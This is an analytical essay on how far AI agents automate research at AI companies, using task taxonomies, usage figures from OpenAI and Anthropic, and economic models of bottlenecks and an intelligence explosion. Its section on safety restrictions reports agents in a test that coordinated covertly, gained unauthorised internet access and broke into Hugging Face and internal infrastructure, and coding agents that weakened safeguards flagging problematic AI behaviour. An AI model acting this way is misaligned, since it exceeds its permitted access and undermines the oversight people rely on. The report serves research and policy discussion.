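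Economists often study automation with O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. Its descriptions are too broad for AI research. For example, one task it lists for computer scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, proposes a separate list of more than sixty tasks at AI companies, grouped into six stages.

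The table shows an invented project at each of these stages. In it, a researcher suspects that a language model would solve physics problems better if its training text contained more worked solutions.

| Stage | What it covers | In the invented project |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Choose this idea over three others and reserve processors for a week |
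| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Plan two small training runs that differ only in the worked solutions |
| Build | Code and datasets | Collect the solutions and remove any that appear in the test |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Start both runs and restart them after a processor fails |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Check that the gain is larger than chance and that other skills did not suffer |
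| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Recommend the solutions for the next large model |

A team may repeat this loop many times with small models. If a change looks useful, the company includes it when training its next main model. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that such training can take three months or more. Agents can prepare the run faster, but once it starts, its length depends mostly on the hardware and the amount of training. This wait is similar to the factory time for OpenAI's Jalapeño chip. A company can avoid part of it by repeatedly improving an existing model with shorter rounds of extra training, though nobody knows how far this can go.

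Epoch AI also rates how far current AI automates each task, on a scale of 0 to 5. At level 3, AI does large pieces of a task under close direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a broad request while a person supervises and approves the result, and at level 5 it needs little or no human involvement. The ratings are Epoch AI's own judgements, which it describes as quite subjective.

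### Agent use at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes the company's research organization up to August. A November sequel with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), continues the account to October. The sequel's figures below come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

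| Agent use per researcher | September report | November report |
|---|---|---|
| Median daily use, at list prices | Over $600 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile of daily use | Over $7,000 | $23,000 |
| Agent workdays for each human workday | 3.1 | 5.7 |

An agent workday is eight hours of running time. Before June, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours in total than its research staff worked. OpenAI says researchers may have switched to more expensive models, in which case the dollar figures exaggerate the growth in work. Running time is no better as a measure of output, since an agent that spends eight hours on a failed repair adds a full workday. OpenAI also counts managers and infrastructure engineers as researchers, so the median covers more than the people who design experiments.

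OpenAI sorted its agents' output, measured in tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), into Epoch AI's stages. In January, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output.

Token counts are a poor guide to a stage's importance, however. A decision to use a month's computing power on one experiment may fit on a page, while the experiment's code takes thousands of lines. Agents could therefore do a lot of planning and still produce few planning tokens. OpenAI does say separately that people set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

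OpenAI estimates that human effort on safety and alignment (making models behave as intended) grew by 77% from January to September, the largest absolute rise of any research area it tracked. It attributes this to new hires, staff who changed teams, and the aftermath of a security incident in July. The figure counts contributions in workweeks, not recorded hours, and does not show that researchers moved because agents had taken over their previous work.

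### Success by length and type of task

For the September report, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge past tasks and estimate how long a person would have needed for each. The company counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish, which probably makes the agents look better, because work with a clear outcome is usually easier to automate. Success generally rose between January and July, but in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, a person had stepped in at least once.

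OpenAI updated the method for its November comparison, which covers tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents succeeded more often on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, which could raise the success rate even if agents didn't improve. For example, if agents consistently completed 60% of routine tasks and 10% of unusual ones, increasing the routine share of delegated work from a quarter to three-quarters would raise the overall success rate from 22.5% to 47.5%, which is about the whole measured increase.

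The table could also understate how much the agents improved. OpenAI found that researchers were increasingly delegating higher-level and longer tasks, and the tasks within each time band may also have become harder. Testing each new model on the same set of tasks would remove this uncertainty, but the results would no longer describe researchers' everyday work.

Success varied just as much by type of task. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users. One likely reason is that serving code has to be both correct and fast. Monitoring may also look easier than it is, because if 70% of runs have no problem, an agent that always reports a healthy run is right 70% of the time.

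OpenAI concluded in September that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Under this definition, people choose the tasks. OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated researcher by March 2028.

### Code and supervised research at Anthropic

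Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides building a new model into engineering and research. Engineering includes writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. According to the company's figures, collected by Chan and colleagues, AI has automated much more of the coding than of the whole job. AI systems wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025.

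If coding took 40% of an engineer's time and AI now does 80% of it without taking any of the engineer's time, Amdahl's formula gives a speed-up of only 1.47 times. The real gain could be smaller because somebody has to review the code, or larger because faster coding lets engineers try things they would once have skipped.

Anthropic estimates in its broader index that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. The figure was under 1% in February according to The Rundown AI, while Chan and colleagues give 1% in March. Claude counts as leading a task when it completes most of the work from a broad request under human supervision, which is nearly the same as Epoch AI's level 4. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired and tested it, and asked an engineer whether to deploy the repair.

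The index weights tasks by the time people spend on them, so it is closer to the p in Amdahl's formula than a count of code would be. If the 26% took no human time, the remaining work would limit the speed-up to 1.35. But some of the ratings come from Claude, so the index would be too high if Claude overestimated its own contribution.

Anthropic's 26% isn't comparable with OpenAI's 46% either, because it is a share of all research and development work, while OpenAI's figure is a success rate on work that people chose to delegate. If researchers delegated a tenth of their two-to-four-hour tasks, agents that succeeded 46% of the time would complete less than 5% of all such tasks.

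Anthropic has also surveyed its staff about how useful its models are. METR (2026), an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that relied on such a survey and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions. Its own earlier research had found that people give poorly calibrated answers to such surveys.

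### Troubleshooting, checking and computing power

OpenAI expects that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. Amdahl's law describes the same mechanism. The company adds that computing power may matter more as other limits ease.

Troubleshooting is the clearest case of a limit that has eased. Researchers whose experiments broke used to ask other teams for help in an internal channel or at regular office hours. During 2026, attendance fell at several of these office hours, and one team stopped holding them so it could work on improving its systems. Posts in the main help channel also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other staffed channel where the questions went. Agents seem to have saved time both for the people who asked questions and for those who answered them. Most of this evidence is anecdotal, though, and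 the number of posts doesn't measure how long problems now take to solve.

Checking results could plausibly become the next limiting stage of AI research. Suppose a researcher delegates tasks that would take them three hours each, spends half an hour reviewing each result, and redoes every failed task by hand. As the success rate rises from 23% to 46% to 79%, the average time the researcher spends per task falls from 2.8 hours to 2.1 to 1.1. Review's share of that time rises from 18% to 24% to 44%, although each review still takes half an hour. Below a success rate of 17%, delegating would take longer than doing every task by hand.

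OpenAI released a large set of AI-generated mathematical results on October 6. The Rundown AI reports that by the next day the company had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Many of the results came with formal proofs that a computer can check. Most conclusions in AI research have no such proof, so people or other models have to check them by repeating the experiment or examining the reasoning, a problem that chip verification shares.

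Agents that help produce ideas can lengthen the queue of ideas waiting for a test. If a research group goes from producing ten ideas a year and testing eight to producing twenty and testing fourteen, its backlog grows by six ideas a year instead of two, even though it tests 75% more. AI researchers can test most ideas on a computer, so the length of their queue depends largely on how much compute they can get.

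The number of experiments is therefore useful to track at an AI company. OpenAI reported that in August its active experimenters ran more experiments each than in any month since tracking began in January 2025. The increase coincided with greater use of agents, but also with significant growth in the company's compute. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a forum comment on OpenAI's charts, reports that by November token use had risen by about 900% since July and lines of code per contributor about eightfold, while experiments per researcher had almost levelled off.

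This is what one would expect if writing code no longer limits research. A reader of an essay by Kwa, who works at METR, calculated how much faster coding could raise code output if every result needs a fixed amount of code. If coding originally took half of research time, even instant coding could only double the output. For an eightfold increase, coding would have had to take at least 87.5% of the time. More likely, OpenAI's researchers now produce much more code for each experiment.

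It is less clear why the number of experiments stopped rising. Compute may have run short, or researchers may have chosen fewer and larger experiments. They may also have run out of ideas worth testing, or of time to analyse the results. Security restrictions after July may also have played a part. One hint comes from a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, in which the median respondent would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to keep the best coding agents for three months. If those two losses are equally bad, losing 1% of compute is worse than losing 1% of staff. But the trade was hypothetical, and people are bad at judging the value of things they have never had to trade.

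### Judging research ideas

If agents can write the code and run the experiments, a company still needs to choose experiments well. People may remain the limit if agents are poor at judging which ideas deserve compute. The evidence on how well agents choose experiments is mixed, and much of it is indirect.

Chan and colleagues cite several successes by AI agents. AI systems have found better solutions than human experts to a research problem in AI safety. In some situations, they have also predicted more accurately which research ideas would work and which next steps were worth taking. One automated system generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, though one accepted paper doesn't show how often such a system's ideas are good. However, GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's research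 that experienced people can complete, though they may need hours or days.

Solving a research problem also takes a different ability from choosing one. An agent working on a set problem can run an experiment, see the result and change its plan, but somebody deciding which project deserves a month of compute has to judge the proposals before anyone has tried them. Agents may therefore be good at solving set problems but poor at choosing them, which would fit the small share of planning in OpenAI's token counts.

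The agents' judgement looks like a limit on research at OpenAI now, but it may not be one for long. The company's researchers are divided about it. In interviews for the November report, they criticized the agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce important insights about the main training stage of that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

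### Safety restrictions on training

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI held back part of its own research, mainly because of how its agents had behaved rather than because the work was difficult. In July, about 1,200 agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests separately. Chan and colleagues describe how the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

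On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure too, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. Compute for this kind of training fell sharply. Most of the experiments that continued on the Astra models until August 6 tested the new safety and security measures.

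A second restriction followed on August 7, when preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might have critical cyberattack abilities. OpenAI moved work on the model into more secure environments. Over the following week, in the workloads OpenAI analysed, the number of processors assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of that drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the processors and that total use fell by about 2%.

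The safety work therefore limited one project without leaving much hardware idle. Whether it delayed OpenAI's research as a whole depends on how useful the substitute experiments were, which processor counts don't measure. OpenAI concludes that compute under new controls will move to other uses. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted more than temporary restrictions. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

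Companies would need these restrictions even if people wrote all their code by hand, because the agents in the Hugging Face incident were taking a test, not assisting researchers. An incident report that OpenAI published in October is a better example of a new limit created by automated research. According to EconoTimes, two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Companies have to supervise agents like these only because agents do part of the research.

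### From faster work to faster progress

The figures on tokens, code and experiments do not measure how quickly models improve. METR came closest to measuring this in an assessment of Anthropic published on November 5. It found that the company's models were improving on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration.

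METR made its estimate without a comparison group, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Progress on clearly defined tasks may also overstate progress on research with vaguer goals. Still, the estimate is more informative than the companies' counts of activity because it concerns results and comes from an outside organization.

The estimate is at least compatible with Anthropic's index. If Claude's 26% of the work took no time, the other 74% would have to go about 1.4 times as fast as before to produce an overall speed-up of 1.9. Agents that only assist with a task could plausibly speed it up that much. Grendel1209 is more sceptical because OpenAI's models are close enough to Anthropic's that a real doubling at Anthropic should be visible at OpenAI too, where experiments per researcher barely rose. That argument has some force, but it assumes that progress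 depends on the number of experiments. If agents also help researchers choose better experiments, progress can speed up without more of them.

Researchers also disagree about how much staff productivity would have to rise to double the pace of progress. Anthropic estimated that the gain would have to be roughly ten times the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as about a fortyfold gain and disputes it, guessing that staff working about five times as fast would be enough.

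The two positions are closer than they look. In Amdahl's formula, a fivefold speedup of staff work doubles the overall speed if that work originally took 63% of the time, and a fortyfold speedup does so if it took 51%. A modest error in estimating that share would therefore greatly change the speedup needed. Chan and colleagues want AI companies to report a related figure, how their research spending divides among people, compute for experiments and compute for running agents.

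## What economic models say about a limiting stage that moves

Amdahl's formula assumes that the automated share of the work is fixed and that more of one task can't make up for less of another. Neither assumption fits AI research well, because agents take over more tasks every few months and researchers can often substitute one kind of work for another. Economic models of research drop both assumptions. In these models, the tasks left to people may limit research permanently, or automation may shrink them so quickly that they never become a firm limit.

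### The cap set by human tasks

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) treats AI research as a large set of tasks. AI can do a share α of them, and only people can do the rest. The tasks combine into research output with an elasticity of substitution σ between 0 and 1. At σ = 0, the scarcest task determines the output, and extra work on the others adds nothing. At higher values, extra work on one task partly makes up for a shortage of work on another. For example, if people are slow to pick promising ideas, agents could test many more variants of each idea, so a mediocre pick would matter less.

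Let L be the amount of human labour, which is also the research output when people do everything. If computing power is unlimited, AI can do any amount of work on its own tasks while people concentrate on theirs. Research capacity still can't exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

At σ = 0, this equals L/(1 − α), which is Amdahl's limit with α in place of p. If AI does 90% of the tasks, ten times as many people can work on each remaining task, and output rises tenfold.

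At σ = 0.5, the exponent is 2, so the same automation raises the cap to 100 times. Output is then one divided by the average of the reciprocals of the tasks' outputs. The automated tasks have unlimited output, so their reciprocals are zero. The remaining tenth get ten units of labour each, so their reciprocals are 0.1. The average is 0.01, so output is 100. Moving people to the remaining tasks provides one factor of ten, and the abundance of automated work provides the other.

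| Automated share | Cap at σ = 0 | Cap at σ = 0.5 | Cap at σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | about 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | about 130,000 |

Tadepalli uses a baseline of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. The baseline comes from Epoch AI's model of how automation affects the whole economy, and nobody has measured the value in AI research. The value matters even at low levels of automation. If the 26% of research work that Anthropic says Claude leads is treated as automated, the baseline caps the speedup at about 2.2 times, compared with 1.35 under Amdahl's formula.

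As α approaches 1, the human share in the denominator approaches zero and the cap rises without limit. Once AI can do every task, human labour no longer limits research. The last few tasks to be automated therefore raise the cap disproportionately. Going from 99% to 99.9% automation raises it tenfold at σ = 0 and a hundredfold at σ = 0.5.

Tadepalli assumes a fixed list of tasks, but automation can create work for people, such as supervising the agents. Suppose AI can do 99 of 100 equally large tasks, and a company then adds ten more of the same size that only people can do. The automated share falls to 99 out of 110, or 90%. At σ = 0.5, the cap falls from 10,000 to 100 times what people could achieve on the same list without AI.

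A steady supply of new tasks can keep α below 1. If AI learns half of the remaining human tasks each year, and new human tasks then add 5% to the list, α settles at about 91%. The cap is then 11 times human output for σ = 0 and 121 times for σ = 0.5.

### Running costs and the speed of automation

Companies have limited computing power, so research output may stay far below the cap. Suppose σ is 0.5, AI can do 90% of the tasks, and the company's computers can do as much work as 100 times its human staff. Research output is then 55 times its original level, while the cap is 100 times that level. Raising the automated share to 99% lifts the cap to 10,000 times the original level but output to only 101 times, because people and AI together can do only 101 times as much work as the human staff alone. To go further, the company needs AI that does more work on the same computers.

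Tadepalli therefore asks whether the cap and the amount of work AI can do on fixed hardware both grow fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Each doubling of cumulative research effort has to more than double both. If it does, AI progress keeps accelerating without more chips or researchers, which economists call a software intelligence explosion.

In the baseline estimate, each doubling of research effort produces 1.07 doublings of efficiency and 3.45 doublings of the cap. Both figures exceed 1, though the efficiency figure only barely does. Tadepalli then drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both figures exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws, and only the efficiency figure fell short in another 37%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too weak to support such an estimate.

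Uncertainty about efficiency explains 45% of the variation in the outcome, while uncertainty about σ explains only 2%, even though the cap depends strongly on σ. This is because the automated share rises so quickly in Tadepalli's estimates that each doubling of research effort shrinks the human share by a factor of about 2.5. Even at σ = 0, this multiplies the cap by about 2.5, which is more than the doubling that the model requires. By these figures, Amdahl's limit would always exist, but it would keep rising faster than research became harder.

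That result depends on how quickly AI becomes able to complete longer tasks. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to better software. Tadepalli converts task length into a share of work automated by using the lengths of 96 tasks from METR's tests, and concludes that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work.

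However, METR's tests are not a random sample of AI research, and real research may contain more long tasks. At the low end of Tadepalli's range, each doubling automates only about 30% of the remaining work. σ would then matter a great deal, because each doubling of research effort would produce 0.54 doublings of the cap at σ = 0, which is too few, and 1.38 at σ = 0.61, which is enough.

### Compute for experiments

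Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs AI researchers. Testing their ideas also takes compute, and a company with a million AI researchers might have no processors left for their experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how well researchers' work can replace research compute. They also call this elasticity σ, but Tadepalli's σ is for substitution between tasks. Their σ can exceed 1, in which case enough work by researchers can make up for a fixed amount of compute, for instance through better design and selection of experiments. If it is below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on research effort no matter how many AI researchers a company runs. If the two inputs start out equal and have equal weight, the ceiling is twice the original effort at an elasticity of 0.5 and 16 times at 0.8.

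Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They compared each company's compute per employee with the price of compute relative to wages. If companies bought much more compute per employee when it became relatively cheap, researchers and compute are easy to substitute for each other. If the ratio hardly changed, the two are needed in fixed proportions.

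Whitfill and Wu made the comparison in two ways. One counts total research compute, and the other counts how many experiments that compute would allow at close to the size of the company's largest models.

| Data used | Elasticity with total compute | Elasticity with frontier-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
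| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

At an elasticity of 2.58, halving the relative price of compute is associated with about six times as much compute per employee, so compute would not block an explosion. The other estimate, −0.10, is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the lowest elasticity the model allows. At zero, doubling the number of researchers achieves nothing unless the number of large experiments also doubles.

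The same history can support both answers. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages, a company's largest models need eight times as much compute, and its research compute per employee also rises eightfold. If the input is total compute, the company responded to a lower price by buying far more, which suggests easy substitution. If the input is frontier-size experiments, the price rose, because each experiment now costs four times as much relative to wages. The company still runs as many per employee as before, which suggests it can't do without them.

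The data can't show which measure is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio that a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption determines how many frontier-size experiments each company could run, which is the quantity used in the second comparison. They warn that the result of that comparison could be badly wrong. The result for total compute is also less secure than they suggest. They describe all their checks as giving similar results, but the estimate of 0.89 is below 1, where compute does impose a ceiling.

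Much depends on whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast from the research organization Forethought, discusses advances that help only at large scale, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Automated researchers with small experiment budgets could miss such advances. Chan and colleagues reply that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that more research might improve these predictions.

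More efficient algorithms don't solve the problem by themselves. They reduce the compute each experiment needs, but they also let the company train a more powerful main model on the same hardware. If experiments have to scale with that model, the company can still run only as many as before.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's view that the strength of this limit determines how far software could progress before compute stopped it. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate for AI research but noted that inputs in other parts of the economy often complement each other. That is a reason to expect some limit, but it gives little idea of the limit's size, as the difference between ceilings of 2 and 16 shows.

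### The case for an intelligence explosion

Chan and colleagues argue that existing evidence is consistent with a "coherent pathway" to an intelligence explosion, in which AI achieves years of AI progress in months or less. Better AI adds to the research workforce, which then produces still better AI. They estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens a day and that an AI needs around 500,000 to do one researcher's daily work. That would equal the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models.

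A larger workforce speeds up progress only if it outweighs diminishing returns. Chan and colleagues take their evidence on this from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). Its central estimates for three areas of AI research are that each doubling of research effort produces between 1.2 and 1.9 doublings of software quality. With average values, each doubling of quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, compared with 40 at a constant pace. Progress would then be more than ten times as fast as today.

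This calculation assumes that AI already does all the research and that neither compute nor data runs short, so it can't be evidence that there are no bottlenecks. In two of the three research areas, the range of plausible estimates extends below 1, where progress would slow down.

Chan and colleagues have no direct data on hard-to-automate tasks and rely on a model. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) link research in different sectors in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, so that better software can help produce better hardware and vice versa. Higher economic output also pays for more research. In a simple simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years if software research is fully automated along with 5% of the work in other sectors. Real growth can't be infinite, so the model stops being useful at that point.

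They argue that bottlenecks from human tasks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. In the task model, if the human share falls from 10% to 1% and then to 0.1%, the cap rises at least tenfold with each step, even though people always have something left to do. The argument fails if the human share stops falling at 1%, or if new tasks raise it again.

AI progress does not currently seem to sustain its own acceleration. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that it would if each one-point rise in an index of AI capability made research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the actual gain since the launch of coding agents at about 9%, though it has been rising. This estimate is rough because it relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers.

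Others expect AI to reach the threshold soon. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and thinks it could happen within months. Patel bases this partly on AI's progress in fields where a computer can check the results.

### Human and organizational change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also consider AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they expect people and organizations to set the pace of its effects on society. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. In the task model, trials are a task that no number of new drug candidates can replace.

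They object that people who predict sudden transformation often skip such obstacles by assuming that superintelligence will remove them, an assumption they call technological determinism. But they don't regard the obstacles as permanent. They want researchers to ask how to make drug testing faster, for instance by doing more of it in computer simulations. An earlier essay by two of them, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the term allows for very large effects.

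Kapoor and colleagues also question the evidence that AI research itself is close to automation. Most tests use tasks with easily verified results, and the group sees a growing gap between AI's performance on these tasks and on open-ended work. In the group's own first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading agents wrote. If the group is right, METR's task lengths overstate how fast α is rising. The workshop paper that Chan and colleagues cite as a success is weak evidence against this view, because workshops can have laxer standards than main conferences.

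Chan and colleagues accept that physical experiments, supply chains and regulation could slow the effects of even superhuman AI. But they argue that AI research depends little on these things, because it is mostly digital, it has many clear measures of success, and a company can use a better model to help develop the next one almost immediately. Hospitals could therefore adopt AI slowly without delaying AI research.

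They also argue that slow institutions could make rapid progress more dangerous. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. Kapoor and colleagues would probably agree with much of this, since they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

The two groups are partly predicting different things. Research inside AI companies could become ten times as fast while medicine and government changed at their usual pace. But the predictions are connected, because in the model by Davidson and colleagues, higher output helps pay for research. Slow adoption would therefore weaken that feedback, especially if experiments need a lot of compute, because companies would then depend on sales to buy more chips.

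### The missing measurements

The evidence is weakest for the elasticity of substitution between research tasks (σ), because the estimates come from models of the wider economy. Companies could learn more by tracking output after agents take over a task. If output keeps rising while the remaining human tasks get no extra staff, other work is substituting for those tasks. If output stalls until people move to those tasks, σ is close to zero.

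How fast α rises is easier to measure. According to Tadepalli, the index behind Anthropic's 26% already includes ratings for 378 categories of work, but the company publishes only the totals. Ratings for each category over several years would show whether AI is working through the hard tasks or only finishing the easy ones.

Because a fixed list of categories can't show how quickly new human tasks appear, companies would also need to record how much time staff spend on work that didn't exist a year earlier, such as reviewing agents' results. The rate of new tasks matters most when automation is nearly complete. In the earlier example, where AI learns half of the remaining human tasks each year, cutting the supply of new tasks from 5% to 1% a year would raise the final automated share from 91% to 98% and the cap at σ = 0 from 11 to 51.

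For compute, the important measurement is how large an experiment must be before its result holds for the company's main models. Whitfill and Wu plan randomized trials to estimate how well labour can replace compute. A company could, for instance, give some teams more compute and others more agents, then compare how much each group improves a model. It could also repeat a sample of small experiments at full size and count how many findings still hold. Both tests would use compute that could otherwise go to research, and their results would be valuable to competitors.
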